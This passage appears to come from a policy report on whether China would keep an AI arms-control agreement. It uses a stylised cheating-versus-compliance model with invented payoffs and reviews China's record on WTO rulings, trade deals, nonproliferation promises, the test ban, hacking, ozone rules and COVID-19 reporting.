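AI may not fall entirely into the dead zone. Mark Daley of Western University in Canada writes in *War on the Rocks* that a large training cluster is a visible industrial site that uses a lot of power. But the same chips may serve commercial customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces, so someone checking a compute cap could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its chips and how its best laboratory organises its work. He adds that better AI would improve monitoring but also make it easier to infer secrets from harmless-looking records. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, think states could eventually monitor large-scale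 AI work while keeping models, data and code confidential, but the hardware they would need is not yet secure enough.

### An example with invented payoffs

According to the political scientist Xinyuan Dai, research on international institutions since the mid-1980s has relied heavily on a simple model, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each state gains by cheating in any one period, but both do better over time if neither cheats. The version below shows how these incentives interact, but its payoffs are invented, so it provides no estimates about China.

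Suppose complying is worth *C* = 3 to a state in each period and cheating is worth *D* = 5. Once the other side detects the cheating and the agreement collapses, each period is worth *P* = 1. The state values each period at *d* = 0.9 of the one before it. Complying for ever is then worth *C*/(1 − *d*) = 30.

Let *p* now stand for the chance that the other side detects cheating in any given period. A state that cheats until it gets caught can expect

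(*D* + *dpP*/(1 − *d*)) / (1 − *d*(1 − *p*)).

The numerator adds the first period's gain to the discounted value of what the state receives after detection, weighted by the chance of detection. The denominator allows for the chance that the state escapes detection and cheats again. If *p* is 50%, cheating is worth about 17.3, far less than complying. If *p* is 10%, it is worth about 31.1, slightly more than complying. The two are equal when *p* is one in nine, or about 11%, so even rather poor monitoring would deter cheating.

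A state that expected the other party to leave soon would in effect have a lower *d*. If *d* were below about 0.67, the state would gain more by cheating than by complying, even with a 50% chance of detection.

### How a decisive lead changes the answer

Many weapons take years to build and shift the balance of power slowly. Some people expect advanced AI to be different, because the first country to build a sufficiently capable system might gain an advantage that nobody could reverse. Suppose, then, that each period of cheating before any detection also brings a 10% chance of a decisive lead, worth 100, which ends the game. At a 50% chance of detection, the value of cheating, *V*, becomes

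*V* = 5 + 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5*V*),

which gives about 32.0. Detection that was more than good enough no longer deters the state.

| Chance of detection per period | Chance of a decisive lead per period | Value of complying | Value of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 30 | 17.3 |
| 10% | None | 30 | 31.1 |
| 50% | 10% | 30 | 32.0 |
| 100% | 10% | 30 | 23.1 |

The chance of detection would now have to exceed about 57%, five times the earlier figure. If the chance of a decisive lead rose above about 18%, even certain detection at the end of each period would not be enough, because the state might already have won by then. The speed of detection would therefore matter as much as its accuracy.

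Better terms could still help. In the case with a 10% chance of a lead and a 50% chance of detection, a state would again do better by complying if compliance were worth a little over 3.2 per period instead of 3, which corresponds to giving it more in return for its restraint. Reducing the value of what it gets after detection from 1 to 0.7, which corresponds to a heavier punishment, would have the same effect.

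Coe and Vaynman are more hopeful. They find that if monitoring revealed no military secrets, two states could always make a deal, however great the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a cheater would only return both sides to the race they would have had without a deal. A deal saves them the cost of that race, and the monitoring state can offer the other some of the saving as a reward for complying. The invented example fixes the reward at 3, so the monitoring state can't offer more. But Coe and Vaynman assume that both states know what each stands to gain, and two governments that each expected to win an AI race might find no deal that satisfied both.

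### What the example leaves out

Real payoffs change as countries grow stronger or weaker. Suppose China caught up and valued restraint at 2 per period instead of 3. Without any chance of a decisive lead, the chance of detection needed to deter it would rise from 11% to 33%. Monitoring that had worked for years could become inadequate without any change in China's leaders or their honesty. Japan's rejection of the naval limits and Russia's violation of the INF Treaty both followed such shifts.

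The example also treats each country as a single player. Downs and colleagues argue that leaders deliberately keep trade penalties low because they expect to want to break the rules themselves when an important industry demands protection. Chinese and American leaders might write weak penalties into an AI treaty for the same reason, so that each could make an exception for an especially valuable model. But domestic change can also help agreements. According to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that the uncertainty caused by new leaders or social unrest can make arms control possible.

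False alarms make complying less attractive, because a state may be punished without having cheated. If an innocent state had a 5% chance of being punished each period, the value of complying would fall from 30 to about 23.8. The detection rate needed to deter cheating, again assuming no decisive lead, would nearly double to 21%. Negotiators therefore can't solve the problem just by making monitors more suspicious.

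The most serious omission for AI may be that governments disagree about whether a decisive lead is possible. With the payoffs above, a government that ruled one out would comply if the chance of detection exceeded 11%, while a government that saw a 10% chance of one would need the chance of detection to exceed 57%. If Washington thought a decisive lead was possible and Beijing doubted it, Washington would demand very intrusive inspections to remove a temptation that Beijing did not feel, and Beijing might well see the demand as an attempt at espionage. Washington would also be more tempted to cheat than Beijing.

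### What a past record can still tell us

If compliance depends mostly on incentives, China's compliance rate in trade or arms control can't be applied to AI. Its record is still useful evidence of what the government values. But a violation is weak evidence of bad faith if the rule was vague or a ministry lacked the staff to carry it out, and compliance is weak evidence of good faith if it was easy.

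How a government responds when caught breaking an agreement also matters. It may correct the violation, deny it for years, or retaliate against the country that complained. The Soviet Union denied the purpose of the Krasnoyarsk radar but later gave in, which suggests that patient pressure could work on it. Similar episodes would help negotiators judge how long an AI dispute with China might last and whether an agreement could survive it.

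A government's record can also change its incentives. Iraq concealed most of its biological weapons programme for years after the Gulf War, until Saddam's son-in-law defected and inspectors learned about it. By 2002 American intelligence agencies expected Iraq to hide its weapons work so well that the lack of direct evidence did little to reassure them, and they wrongly concluded that it was still pursuing such weapons. A government with a reputation for cheating is more likely to face false accusations, so it gains less by complying, even if its present leaders intend to keep their word.

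## China's record on trade commitments

When China joined the WTO in December 2001, it accepted more than twenty existing agreements, cut its tariffs sharply and took on some obligations that most other members did not have. Sceptics say its conduct since then proves that it takes the benefits of an agreement and avoids the duties. A student brief published by GW Law calls China a "free rider" that gained stable access to foreign markets while keeping a state-led economy. Others think the Chinese government obeys specific rulings but evades broad promises.

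These two views partly answer different questions. The Cato Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, distinguishes between how China responds when it loses a WTO case and whether it keeps its WTO obligations in general. China's record after losing cases is reasonably good, but its general compliance is much harder to judge because nobody has ruled on most of the commitments its trading partners complain about.

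### How China responded to WTO rulings

A WTO case begins with talks between the two governments. If these fail, a panel of independent experts decides whether the disputed measure breaks the rules. Until 2019 the loser could appeal to a standing court, the Appellate Body. The loser gets a reasonable time to change the measure. If it doesn't, the winner may raise tariffs on the loser's goods by roughly the amount of the continuing harm, but it gets no compensation for the harm it suffered earlier.

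By October 2021, other WTO members had filed 47 complaints against China, covering 34 separate matters. China had settled 15 of these matters and carried out rulings in 12 others, one only in part. One had lapsed and six were unresolved, including two about grain in which the United States disputed China's claim that it had complied.

China complied only partly with a 2009 WTO ruling against its state monopoly on importing books, recordings and films. The government considered the monopoly essential to censorship. It opened the import of books and recordings to other companies, at least in law, but kept the monopoly on films and agreed to admit more American ones instead.

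*Paper Compliance* (Webster, 2013) credits China with a strong record of implementing rulings and with reforming its legal system to fit the WTO. It still concludes that much of this was compliance on paper, because a new law does not guarantee new behaviour. Payment cards later became an example. A panel found in 2012 that China had discriminated against foreign card networks, and China revised its regulations. But American Express did not get a licence to clear domestic payments until June 2020, and Mastercard's joint venture did not get one until November 2023.

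China also gained because WTO disputes move slowly. Every dispute that went to a ruling, except anti-dumping cases, took at least three years from the first talks to implementation. A case about discriminatory charges on imported car parts took about three and a half years, and by the end China had the world's second-largest car industry by output. China imposed anti-dumping duties on American chicken in 2010, lost the original case in 2013, and kept duties in place until February 2018. A state can break WTO rules for years, change the measure when it loses, and still have a good record of compliance.

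Many of the changes were easy for Beijing because they fitted reforms it already wanted. Downs and colleagues found this weakness in compliance rates generally. Rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons, were a harder case because China had a near-monopoly to protect. It limited exports with duties and quotas, which it defended as conservation. China lost the WTO case in 2014 and removed the limits the next year. In 2016 the United States and the European Union complained about similar limits on other raw materials, and China quickly removed those too.

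But in April 2025, during a tariff war with Washington, China put export controls on seven rare earths. This time it used licences and justified them on grounds of national security, for which WTO rules contain an exception. The 2014 ruling had changed China's methods for a decade, but China still wanted to control the supply.

### The promises that no panel has judged

China also made broad promises in 2001. It said that market forces would set prices in every sector, with limited exceptions, that state firms would buy and sell on commercial grounds, and that officials would not make foreign companies hand over technology in return for permission to invest. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) has complained for years in annual reports to Congress that China's subsidies, state firms and pressure on foreign companies to hand over technology conflict with the principles the WTO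 is based on.

USTR's latest findings, from November 2026, list nine Chinese practices, including industrial planning, extensive manufacturing subsidies and help for state firms on non-commercial terms, according to China Money Network's *U.S. Proposes New Tariffs on China and 13 Other Trade Partners* (2026). The complaint has substance, but the findings don't show that China broke a treaty. USTR (2026) judged only that the practices were "unreasonable" and burdened American commerce. It reached the same conclusion about 13 other economies, including Japan, Switzerland and the European Union.

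Pressure to transfer technology is particularly hard to prove, since an official can apply it in a private meeting about a licence. The United States and the European Union each filed a WTO complaint about it. China then revised its rules. An investment law that took effect in 2020 forbids officials to force transfers by administrative means, but outsiders can't easily tell whether officials obey it.

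Grant Aldonas was the US under secretary of commerce for international trade when China joined the WTO. In *The WTO and the Rule of Law in China* (2023), he argues that other members agreed to admit China partly because its leaders, Jiang Zemin and Zhu Rongji, were moving towards the rule of law. In the decade after China first let citizens sue government agencies, courts heard nearly 600,000 such cases and the citizens won 40% of them. Aldonas says Xi Jinping reversed course by expanding the state sector and putting the courts more firmly under the party. He would judge China by whether its trading partners received the benefits they reasonably expected. WTO rules allow a complaint on that basis even when a member has broken no specific rule.

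Aldonas does not think China joined the WTO in bad faith. He says critics rarely acknowledge how much effort Beijing put into complying, and he blames a later leader, Xi, for the failure. That makes China's WTO membership the best available test of how well a Chinese commitment survives a change of leader, and the result is mixed. Under Xi, China kept carrying out specific rulings but abandoned the direction of reform its partners had counted on.

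China's trading partners never properly tested its broad promises either. In China's first 20 years as a WTO member, no government brought a case under the clauses on market prices and commercial decisions by state firms. They may have feared losing, since the clauses are vague and Chinese ministries hold much of the evidence. An AI agreement that relied on each side's expectations of how the other would change would have the same problem.

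### The purchases promised in 2020

The Phase One agreement, which the first Trump administration and Beijing signed on 15 January 2020, replaced some of this vagueness with numbers. China promised to buy at least $200 billion more in American goods and services over 2020 and 2021 than it would have bought at 2017 levels. That total included targets of $32 billion for farm products and $52.4 billion for energy (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

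Chad Bown of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank in Washington, tracked the purchases. His final count, reported in The Jakarta Post's *China didn't buy any of $200 billion US exports pledged in deal* (2022), was that China bought $288.8 billion of the $502.4 billion it had promised, or 57%. If it had kept buying at the 2017 rate, it would have bought about $302 billion, so it bought none of the additional $200 billion. The US government later put the commitment at more than $535 billion and the shortfall at more than $217 billion, which means China bought about 59% of what it had promised.

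The pandemic was only partly to blame for the shortfall, according to a Peterson Institute report on the first year, when purchases were more than 40% below target (Fortune, 2021). Bown told The Diplomat (2022) that the target was "unrealistic from the start". Aircraft sales had stopped before the signing because of faults in Boeing's 737 MAX, and tariffs from the trade war had cut American car exports.

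The economist Chang-Tai Hsieh (2022) welcomed China's failure to meet the purchase targets. He argues that China could have met them only by using the opaque, non-market tools that American firms had long complained about. Beijing would have had to tell companies what to buy, even though other chapters of the agreement were meant to reduce state interference.

These are good reasons why China missed the targets, but they don't explain why it signed. Beijing knew its own demand for soybeans and aircraft better than Washington did. It seems to have accepted targets it was unlikely to reach because it wanted to stop the tariffs from rising, and it succeeded. The Diplomat quotes Bown as saying that neither side imposed new tariffs in 2020 or 2021, after 18 months of increases had brought the average tariff to about 20%. China's refusal to sign the American declaration on military AI suggested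 that it takes the wording of commitments seriously, but Phase One is evidence against that.

Phase One had no neutral judge. The two governments would discuss a complaint for 90 days, after which either could take "proportionate" action. Washington did not use this procedure to punish the shortfall. Instead, in October 2025, almost four years after the purchasing period ended, it opened an investigation under American trade law (USTR, *Initiation of Section 301 Investigation*, 2025). In that notice, USTR also accuses China of failing to keep its promises on intellectual property, technology transfer, agriculture and financial services, but it gives figures only for the purchases. Baker Botts (2025), a law firm, points out that the notice does not mention the agreement's own dispute procedure. The investigation opened days before Trump met Xi in South Korea, which suggests that Washington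 wanted leverage at least as much as compliance.

In February 2026 China's commerce ministry said that China had met its obligations under the phase-one trade deal despite the pandemic, including those on the "expansion of trade cooperation", according to Xinhua's *China hopes U.S. will view implementation of phase-one trade deal objectively, rationally*. The ministry accused the United States of breaking the spirit of the agreement by tightening export controls. American export data plainly show that China did not meet its purchase commitments. It may have done better on its regulatory promises; American Express, for example, got its licence five months after the signing.

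### The truce of 2025 and 2026

Trump raised tariffs on China steeply in early 2025, and China retaliated by restricting rare earth exports and buying far fewer American crops. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a truce in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October. The truce consists of separate announcements that each government can reverse, so it is at most a political commitment. It still shows how both governments behave when they can check each other's conduct month by month.

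| Commitment | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| China: buy 25 million tonnes of soybeans a year | On course |
| China: buy $17 billion a year of other farm goods (added in May 2026) | $7.2 billion in January to September, with no agreed starting date |
| China: suspend its ban on sending gallium, germanium and antimony to the US | Suspension extended to 27 January 2027 |
| China: suspend additional controls on rare earths | Suspension extended to 10 January 2027, but shipments disappoint Washington |
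| US: keep tariffs from Trump's second term within an agreed limit | Proposed new tariffs stay at the 20% limit, with an option of 40% |
| US: suspend fees on Chinese ships in American ports | Suspended from 10 November 2025 |

Soybeans are China's clearest success. By 29 October 2026, exporters had sold China about 8.2 million tonnes in a marketing year that began in September (Good 2026, *US Soybean Sales Race Ahead as China Presses for Tariff Cuts*). But the promise required little of China, which was largely agreeing to end its own retaliation. The head of the US soybean export council told Global Times that 25 million tonnes would bring sales back in line with the 24.2 million of 2024/25 (Yin 2026, *US soybean export council highlights China market's key role*).

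Purchases of other farm goods are on course for a seven-year low. According to a Reuters analysis in Head Topics' *China US Agriculture Trade Deal Under Scrutiny*, it was unclear whether China was breaking its promise, because the White House had not said whether the period for the purchases began in May or would begin only when China had finalised some tariff cuts. Weak demand makes the target hard to reach unless Beijing orders state buyers to act. Phase One had the same problem. In September, Bessent treated the slow buying as a shortfall, according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, had predicted that the new pledges would achieve little, which looks right for corn and meat but wrong for soybeans.

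The dispute about rare earths is more serious. In November 2025 the White House announced that China would in effect remove its controls, while Beijing spoke of suspending particular measures. In VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund stresses that China has kept its general licensing requirements and its ban on exports for American military use. Officials can therefore approve licences slowly without ending the suspension. In August 2026 China shipped 512 tonnes of rare-earth magnets to the United States, 13% less than a year earlier and 20% less than in July, according to MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026). One month's figure doesn't prove that officials were holding back shipments. But the White House was worried enough to say in September that it wanted them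 to return to "appropriate levels" (Fortune, *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026), a term neither government has defined.

The United States has kept its commitments in a similar way. It suspended the port fees on schedule (USTR, 2025). But China's commerce ministry said that the chip rules of November 2026 violated understandings between the two leaders, and it threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). No published text shows whether the rules violated those understandings. Eight days after Washington announced the rules, China extended the pause on its minerals ban anyway. The next day, Washington proposed the 20% tariff, which The Standard's *Trump's new tariffs aim to prise global trade from China's grip* describes as within the truce but leaving room for more.

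The United States and China have both kept their trade truce in place, although each thinks the other has not fully complied with it. This is modest evidence that China will keep an agreement when relations worsen, as long as it can still retaliate. China has also been unwilling to give up that ability. Finance.ua's *США та Китай продовжили торговельне перемир’я до 2027 року* reports that Wu Xinbo of Fudan University, a former adviser to China's foreign ministry, said two months would not free the Americans from their dependence on Chinese rare earths and that they would have to come back and ask for more. It also says that Beijing had wanted a longer extension than Washington did.

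### American conduct at the WTO

The United States has done more than China to weaken the WTO's courts. From 2017 it blocked every appointment to the Appellate Body, which lost its quorum on 11 December 2019 and has not been able to hear a new appeal since. The Biden administration continued the policy. American officials objected, with some reason, that the judges created obligations governments had never negotiated, and some other members partly agreed. But any government that loses before a panel can now keep the ruling from taking legal force by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no judges to hear the case.

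The United States has used this escape. In September 2020 a panel found that Trump's first tariffs on China broke WTO rules, and the United States appealed the next month. In December 2022 other panels ruled against its tariffs on steel and aluminium. The Biden administration rejected their reasoning, said that it alone could judge American national security, and appealed too.

China did the same in 2023, after a panel ruled against the tariffs it had imposed in response to American tariffs on steel and aluminium. But in 2020 it had joined the European Union and others in a substitute system, whose members accept arbitration of appeals in disputes among themselves. The United States has not joined, so at least in trade, China currently accepts more neutral judgment than the United States does.

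Even before 2017 the American record was uneven, and the size of the threatened penalty seems to have mattered. In December 2015 the WTO authorised Canada and Mexico to retaliate by about $1 billion a year over American rules on labelling meat, and Congress repealed the rules within two weeks. Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean state of about 100,000 people, won a case over online gambling in 2005 and later received the right to retaliate by $21 million a year, but the United States has still not complied.

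The US Supreme Court has recently constrained Trump's tariffs more than the WTO has. In February 2026 it struck down the emergency tariffs he had imposed the year before. For a time this left China facing a lower rate than American allies, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US it will respond if trade probe spurs new tariffs*. By November the administration had begun rebuilding the tariffs under another law, according to National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026). Like China on rare earths, the US lost in court, withdrew the measure and looked for a different legal basis.

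### Precision, neutral rulings and penalties

China has complied best when a commitment was precise, a neutral body had ruled on it and breaking it would bring a credible penalty. All three conditions were met when the WTO ruled on particular taxes, quotas and subsidies, and China changed the measure in nearly every case. China largely disregarded its broad promises about market forces, which were vague and which no neutral body ever ruled on.

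Exact targets were not enough to make China comply with the Phase One deal. No neutral body could rule on whether China had met them, and the United States did not punish the shortfall. China is keeping its soybean pledge. That pledge has no neutral judge either, but the United States can raise tariffs again when the truce expires. A penalty that can be imposed soon and easily may therefore matter more than a court.

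The evidence for this pattern is moderate at best. There are few cases, and China's own interests could explain most of them, because it usually complied when it had little to lose. It kept the film monopoly despite a precise ruling, which suggests that none of the three features is enough to secure compliance when the party's control is at stake. Beijing might also see its most capable AI models as a matter of party control.

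An AI agreement could be precise about some things, such as a numerical cap on training compute, but the two governments have not publicly defined the "AI incident" that their new channel is supposed to handle. A neutral ruling seems the least likely of the three, given how Washington has treated the Appellate Body and how both governments guard their security decisions. Each side could penalize the other, for example by restricting chips or minerals, but it would have to decide for itself when to do so, as in the truce.

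Fast enforcement would matter more for an AI treaty than it does in trade. If the treaty copied the WTO's procedure, either country could train a forbidden model, argue about it for three years and delete it after losing the case. That country would count as having complied, even though it could have used the model the whole time.

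## China's record on security, environmental and health commitments

China's promises about weapons, hacking, pollution and disease are better evidence than most of its trade commitments of what it does when it might get away with a violation. Foreign companies usually notice when China keeps their goods out, but it is much harder for foreign governments to detect shipments of missile parts to Pakistan or a small underground nuclear test in Xinjiang.

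Some of these promises also required China to give up much more than others. China valued its missile sales to Pakistan because both countries are rivals of India. It had little to lose by closing small factories that made a banned chemical.

### China's approach to arms control

American negotiators have usually wanted numerical limits on weapons and detailed ways to check compliance. China has put more weight on declarations of intent, rules of behaviour and self-restraint, as Gallagher explains in *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (2019). In its best-known declaration, made at the time of its first nuclear test in 1964, China promised never to use nuclear weapons first. Nobody can verify that promise, and American officials have tended to dismiss such pledges as propaganda.

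Chinese experts don't reject verification, but Gallagher finds that they may refuse voluntary measures that they would accept in a binding treaty. China's record on the Chemical Weapons Convention fits this pattern. *Rebuilding Bilateral Consensus* (Medeiros, 2001) reports that China put a vice-premier in charge of carrying out the convention and accepted more than a dozen inspections in the first few years. The United States was slower because members of Congress tried to change some of the requirements. China probably gave up little that its armed forces wanted. Even so, Beijing might accept inspectors under an AI treaty even if it had refused them as part of a dialogue.

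China has been much less willing to accept limits on its nuclear arsenal. In 1982 it offered to join in reductions once the United States and the Soviet Union had halved their arsenals and stopped testing and making nuclear weapons. It still wants the United States and Russia to make cuts first. When Donald Trump raised three-way talks with Russia in September 2026, Xi Jinping pointed out that the American and Russian arsenals were larger, according to Scripps News' *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*. China has about 600 warheads and the United States about 5,000.

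In 2019, when China had about 300 warheads, Gallagher could still cite its small arsenal as evidence of restraint. China has since doubled that number. This broke no agreement, because China had never promised to limit its arsenal. It had restrained itself for decades, but other countries had no way to make it continue.

At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, China's delegate said that weapons must always remain under human control, but China did not sign the joint declaration. The United States also declined, and only 35 of the 85 countries present signed. A Beijing Daily reporter quoted in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* said that China found the wording vague and feared it would preserve the lead of countries that had started earlier. He added that both powers doubted anyone could verify such rules.

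### Missiles for Pakistan and nuclear technology for Iran

In the 1990s American officials spent years trying to stop Chinese companies, many of them state-owned, from selling missile and nuclear technology. Much of the argument concerned the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a set of voluntary guidelines aimed mainly at missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. China never joined, but it made a series of promises. The table draws on Medeiros and the Congressional Research Service's *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles*.

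| Date | What China promised | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| November 1991 to February 1992 | To follow the MTCR guidelines, tentatively | US sanctions in 1991 |
| October 1994 | Not to export missiles in the MTCR's main class | US sanctions in 1993 |
| May 1996 | To help only nuclear facilities that are open to international inspectors | A dispute over Chinese help for Pakistan's nuclear programme, with US sanctions under discussion |
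| October 1997 | Not to start any new nuclear cooperation with Iran | A US offer to put a 1985 agreement on nuclear trade into effect |
| November 2000 | Not to help any country develop missiles that can deliver nuclear weapons, and to publish export controls | A US finding that Pakistan had received Chinese missiles |

All of these were political commitments. China's binding obligation came from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it joined in March 1992. The treaty forbids China from helping other countries acquire nuclear weapons.

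China did not keep its missile promises well. The United States suspected from the early 1990s that China was sending M-11 missiles to Pakistan, but the Clinton administration took eight years to conclude that Pakistan had received complete missiles. It then waived sanctions in return for China's November 2000 promise. Within months, a Chinese company had reportedly sent 12 shipments of parts for newer Pakistani missiles, and the United States imposed sanctions in September 2001. China published the promised export controls in August 2002, two months before a summit. American intelligence agencies were still reporting missile-related sales to Pakistan in 2011, though they described the sellers as mainly private.

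Part of the dispute over Chinese missile sales to Pakistan was about wording. A senior Chinese arms control official said that China did not necessarily regard the M-11 missile as able to carry a nuclear weapon. The State Department told Congress that China had accepted the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) but not its list of controlled parts. China could therefore promise not to sell missiles while Chinese companies helped Pakistan build its own. Medeiros also describes a pattern in which Chinese officials first denied a sale, sometimes reluctantly admitted it, and then perhaps changed their policy.

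China did more to keep its promise about Iran. *U.S. Policy and Chinese Proliferation to Iran* (Eisenstadt, 1997) reports that China gave the promise in writing and kept the right to finish two projects already under way. Early in 1998, American officials quietly complained about a planned sale to Iran of chemicals with nuclear uses. Chinese officials investigated and cancelled the sale.

In 2001 American intelligence agencies dropped their earlier judgment that China seemed to be keeping its promise. In 2003 George Tenet, the director of the CIA, warned that Chinese firms might be "backing away" from it. Over the next few years Chinese companies reportedly supplied Iran with special metals, valves and gauges useful for enriching uranium. But the Chinese state is not known to have started another major nuclear project in Iran in those years. The promise seems to have ended large official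 projects, which foreigners could see, but not smaller sales by companies.

China also had less reason to break this promise. Washington offered access to American nuclear technology in return, and Jiang Zemin made the first state visit to the United States by a Chinese leader in more than a decade. Iran also mattered much less to China's defence than Pakistan did. Rising Powers Initiative's *Reluctant Restraint*, a summary of a later book by Medeiros, credits American diplomacy with a significant and lasting role in changing China's behaviour. The table supports that view but also suggests that diplomacy had a limited effect, because Washington had to obtain a new promise on missiles every few years.

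China has openly supplied nuclear reactors to Pakistan. In May 2004, just before it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, it signed a contract for a second reactor at Chashma. The group's members agree not to supply reactors to countries which, like Pakistan, keep some of their nuclear sites closed to inspectors, but the rule exempts older contracts. China later built two more reactors at Chashma, which it said were "based on" a 2003 agreement, although American officials called them inconsistent with its obligations.

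### The test ban and the explosion alleged in 2020

China and the United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996, but neither has ratified it, which is partly why it is not in force. Under international law, a signatory is still expected not to do anything that would defeat a treaty's purpose, and both governments say they have stopped testing.

China gave up nuclear tests it wanted when it signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. It was modernising its nuclear weapons and had carried out only 45 tests by the usual count, against more than 1,000 by the United States. During the negotiations it stopped demanding an exception for peaceful nuclear explosions and accepted on-site inspections, provided that at least 30 members of the treaty's executive body voted for each one. Medeiros attributes the decision to sign largely to foreign pressure. Central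 Asian countries had protested against Chinese tests, and Japan had suspended loans.

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US undersecretary of state for arms control, accused China of setting off a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020. He said China had hidden it by "decoupling", setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity that muffles the shock. American officials have since estimated the explosion at about 10 tons of TNT, less than a thousandth the size of the Hiroshima bomb.

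Nobody outside the US government has confirmed that China carried out a nuclear test in 2020. The test ban organisation's monitoring network recorded two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart on the day of the alleged test, but it can only reliably detect explosions of about 500 tons or more. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, reports that NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a signal from around Lop Nur, China's test site, that could have come from an explosion or an earthquake. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, compared satellite images of one group of tunnels from March and June 2020 and saw no significant change. They note that the site is large and an underground test might leave no visible trace.

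China calls the accusation groundless and says Washington wants an excuse to test again. Trump had made this reply somewhat more plausible in October 2025 by saying that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. But China has also made the accusation harder to check. Newsday quotes Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, as saying that China refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as those the United States allows near its Nevada site.

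If the accusation is true, China secretly broke a promise for a fairly small gain. American scientists concluded in 2012 that tests below 100 tons would help mainly with safety and simple, low-yield bombs. If it is false, the United States has accused China of a violation that China can't easily disprove. In either case, inspectors could have visited the site if the treaty had been in force, and both governments share the blame for the fact that it isn't.

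China and the United States have discussed the matter quietly this year. In October 2026 CNN reported that China had proposed visits to each side's weapons laboratories and that American officials were also open to visits to test sites. Senior Chinese officials denied making the proposal, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). On 30 September the United States set off a conventional explosion underground to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026).

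### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

On 25 September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi announced that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets to help its own companies. This too was a political commitment. It did not cover spying for national security, which both countries continued.

In *Red Line Drawn* (2016), the American security company FireEye counted successful intrusions by 72 groups that it believed were based in China. The number fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016. Most of the fall came before the pledge, starting in mid-2014.

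FireEye suggested several reasons for the fall in hacking. In May 2014 the United States had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies. Xi was also reorganising the armed forces and cracking down on officers who used state resources for private gain. Shortly before the 2015 summit, American officials revealed that they were preparing sanctions. The pledge may have confirmed a change Beijing had already decided to make, which would also explain why Xi agreed to it. Hacking may also have fallen less than it appeared to, because hackers who become more careful are harder to detect.

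The improvement did not last. Private security firms reported violations within months, and US National Security Agency officials later agreed, according to Defense One's *China's Credibility Problem*. In December 2018 the United States charged two men with a long hacking campaign against technology companies and said they had worked with China's Ministry of State Security. China denied the accusations. By then the two countries were in a trade war, and Beijing had less to lose by offending Washington. The agreement's wording had also left room for argument about what it banned, since a jet engine design can help both an air force and a manufacturer.

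### Banned chemicals in eastern China

The Montreal Protocol binds its parties to phase out CFC-11, an ozone-destroying chemical that factories once used to make insulating foam. Developing countries had to stop producing it by 2010, and China reported that it had stopped in 2007.

In 2018 the atmospheric scientist Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that worldwide emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, evidently because someone was making it again. That summer the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found 18 Chinese foam companies that admitted using it, mostly because it was cheap.

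Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced much of the global rise in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China* (2019). They used air measurements from stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma, along with computer models of the wind that carried the air there. Eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012, which accounted for 40% to 60% of the global rise. Most of the increase came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The stations could not detect emissions from western China or much of the rest of the world, so the other sources remained uncertain.

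Chinese officials said the illegal production they had found was too small to explain these figures. They still inspected foam makers across the country, closed illegal plants and promised more monitoring. By 2019, emissions from eastern China had returned to their pre-2013 level.

Of these cases, this is China's best result and the one in which it had the least to lose by complying. Small producers had evaded a central order for profit, and the state gained nothing from protecting them. Foreigners could also measure the pollution without China's permission, so officials in Beijing could not hope the complaint would go away. Even so, the violation went on for about six years before anyone published evidence of it.

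### The first weeks of COVID-19

The International Health Regulations bind nearly every country. A government must tell the World Health Organization (WHO) about an outbreak within 24 hours of judging that it might become an international emergency, and must keep sharing what it learns. Governments agreed to these rules in 2005, after China concealed the spread of SARS for months.

On 31 December 2019 the WHO's office in China learned of an unusual pneumonia in Wuhan from a notice on the city health commission's website. It asked for information the next day and got a reply on 3 January. That day China's national health commission told laboratories not to publish findings about the disease without permission. Several decoded the virus's genome within days, but the government did not release it. On 11 January Zhang Yongzhen, a scientist in Shanghai, allowed a colleague to publish his sequence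 without official approval. The government shared its own sequences within a day, and the authorities temporarily closed Zhang's laboratory.

On 14 January 2020, the head of China's National Health Commission privately told provincial officials that the COVID-19 outbreak was the most serious challenge since SARS, according to internal documents obtained by the Associated Press. The government did not tell the public until 20 January that the virus was spreading from person to person. Officials in Wuhan had also hidden cases from their superiors, but the national government was responsible for this delay.

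No court has ruled on whether China broke the regulations. China clearly failed to share important information promptly, though it shared the genome much sooner than it had admitted the scale of SARS. It admitted a WHO team to Wuhan in early 2021 but in July rejected plans for a second phase of the investigation. In 2025 the WHO's advisers said China still had not provided hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients.

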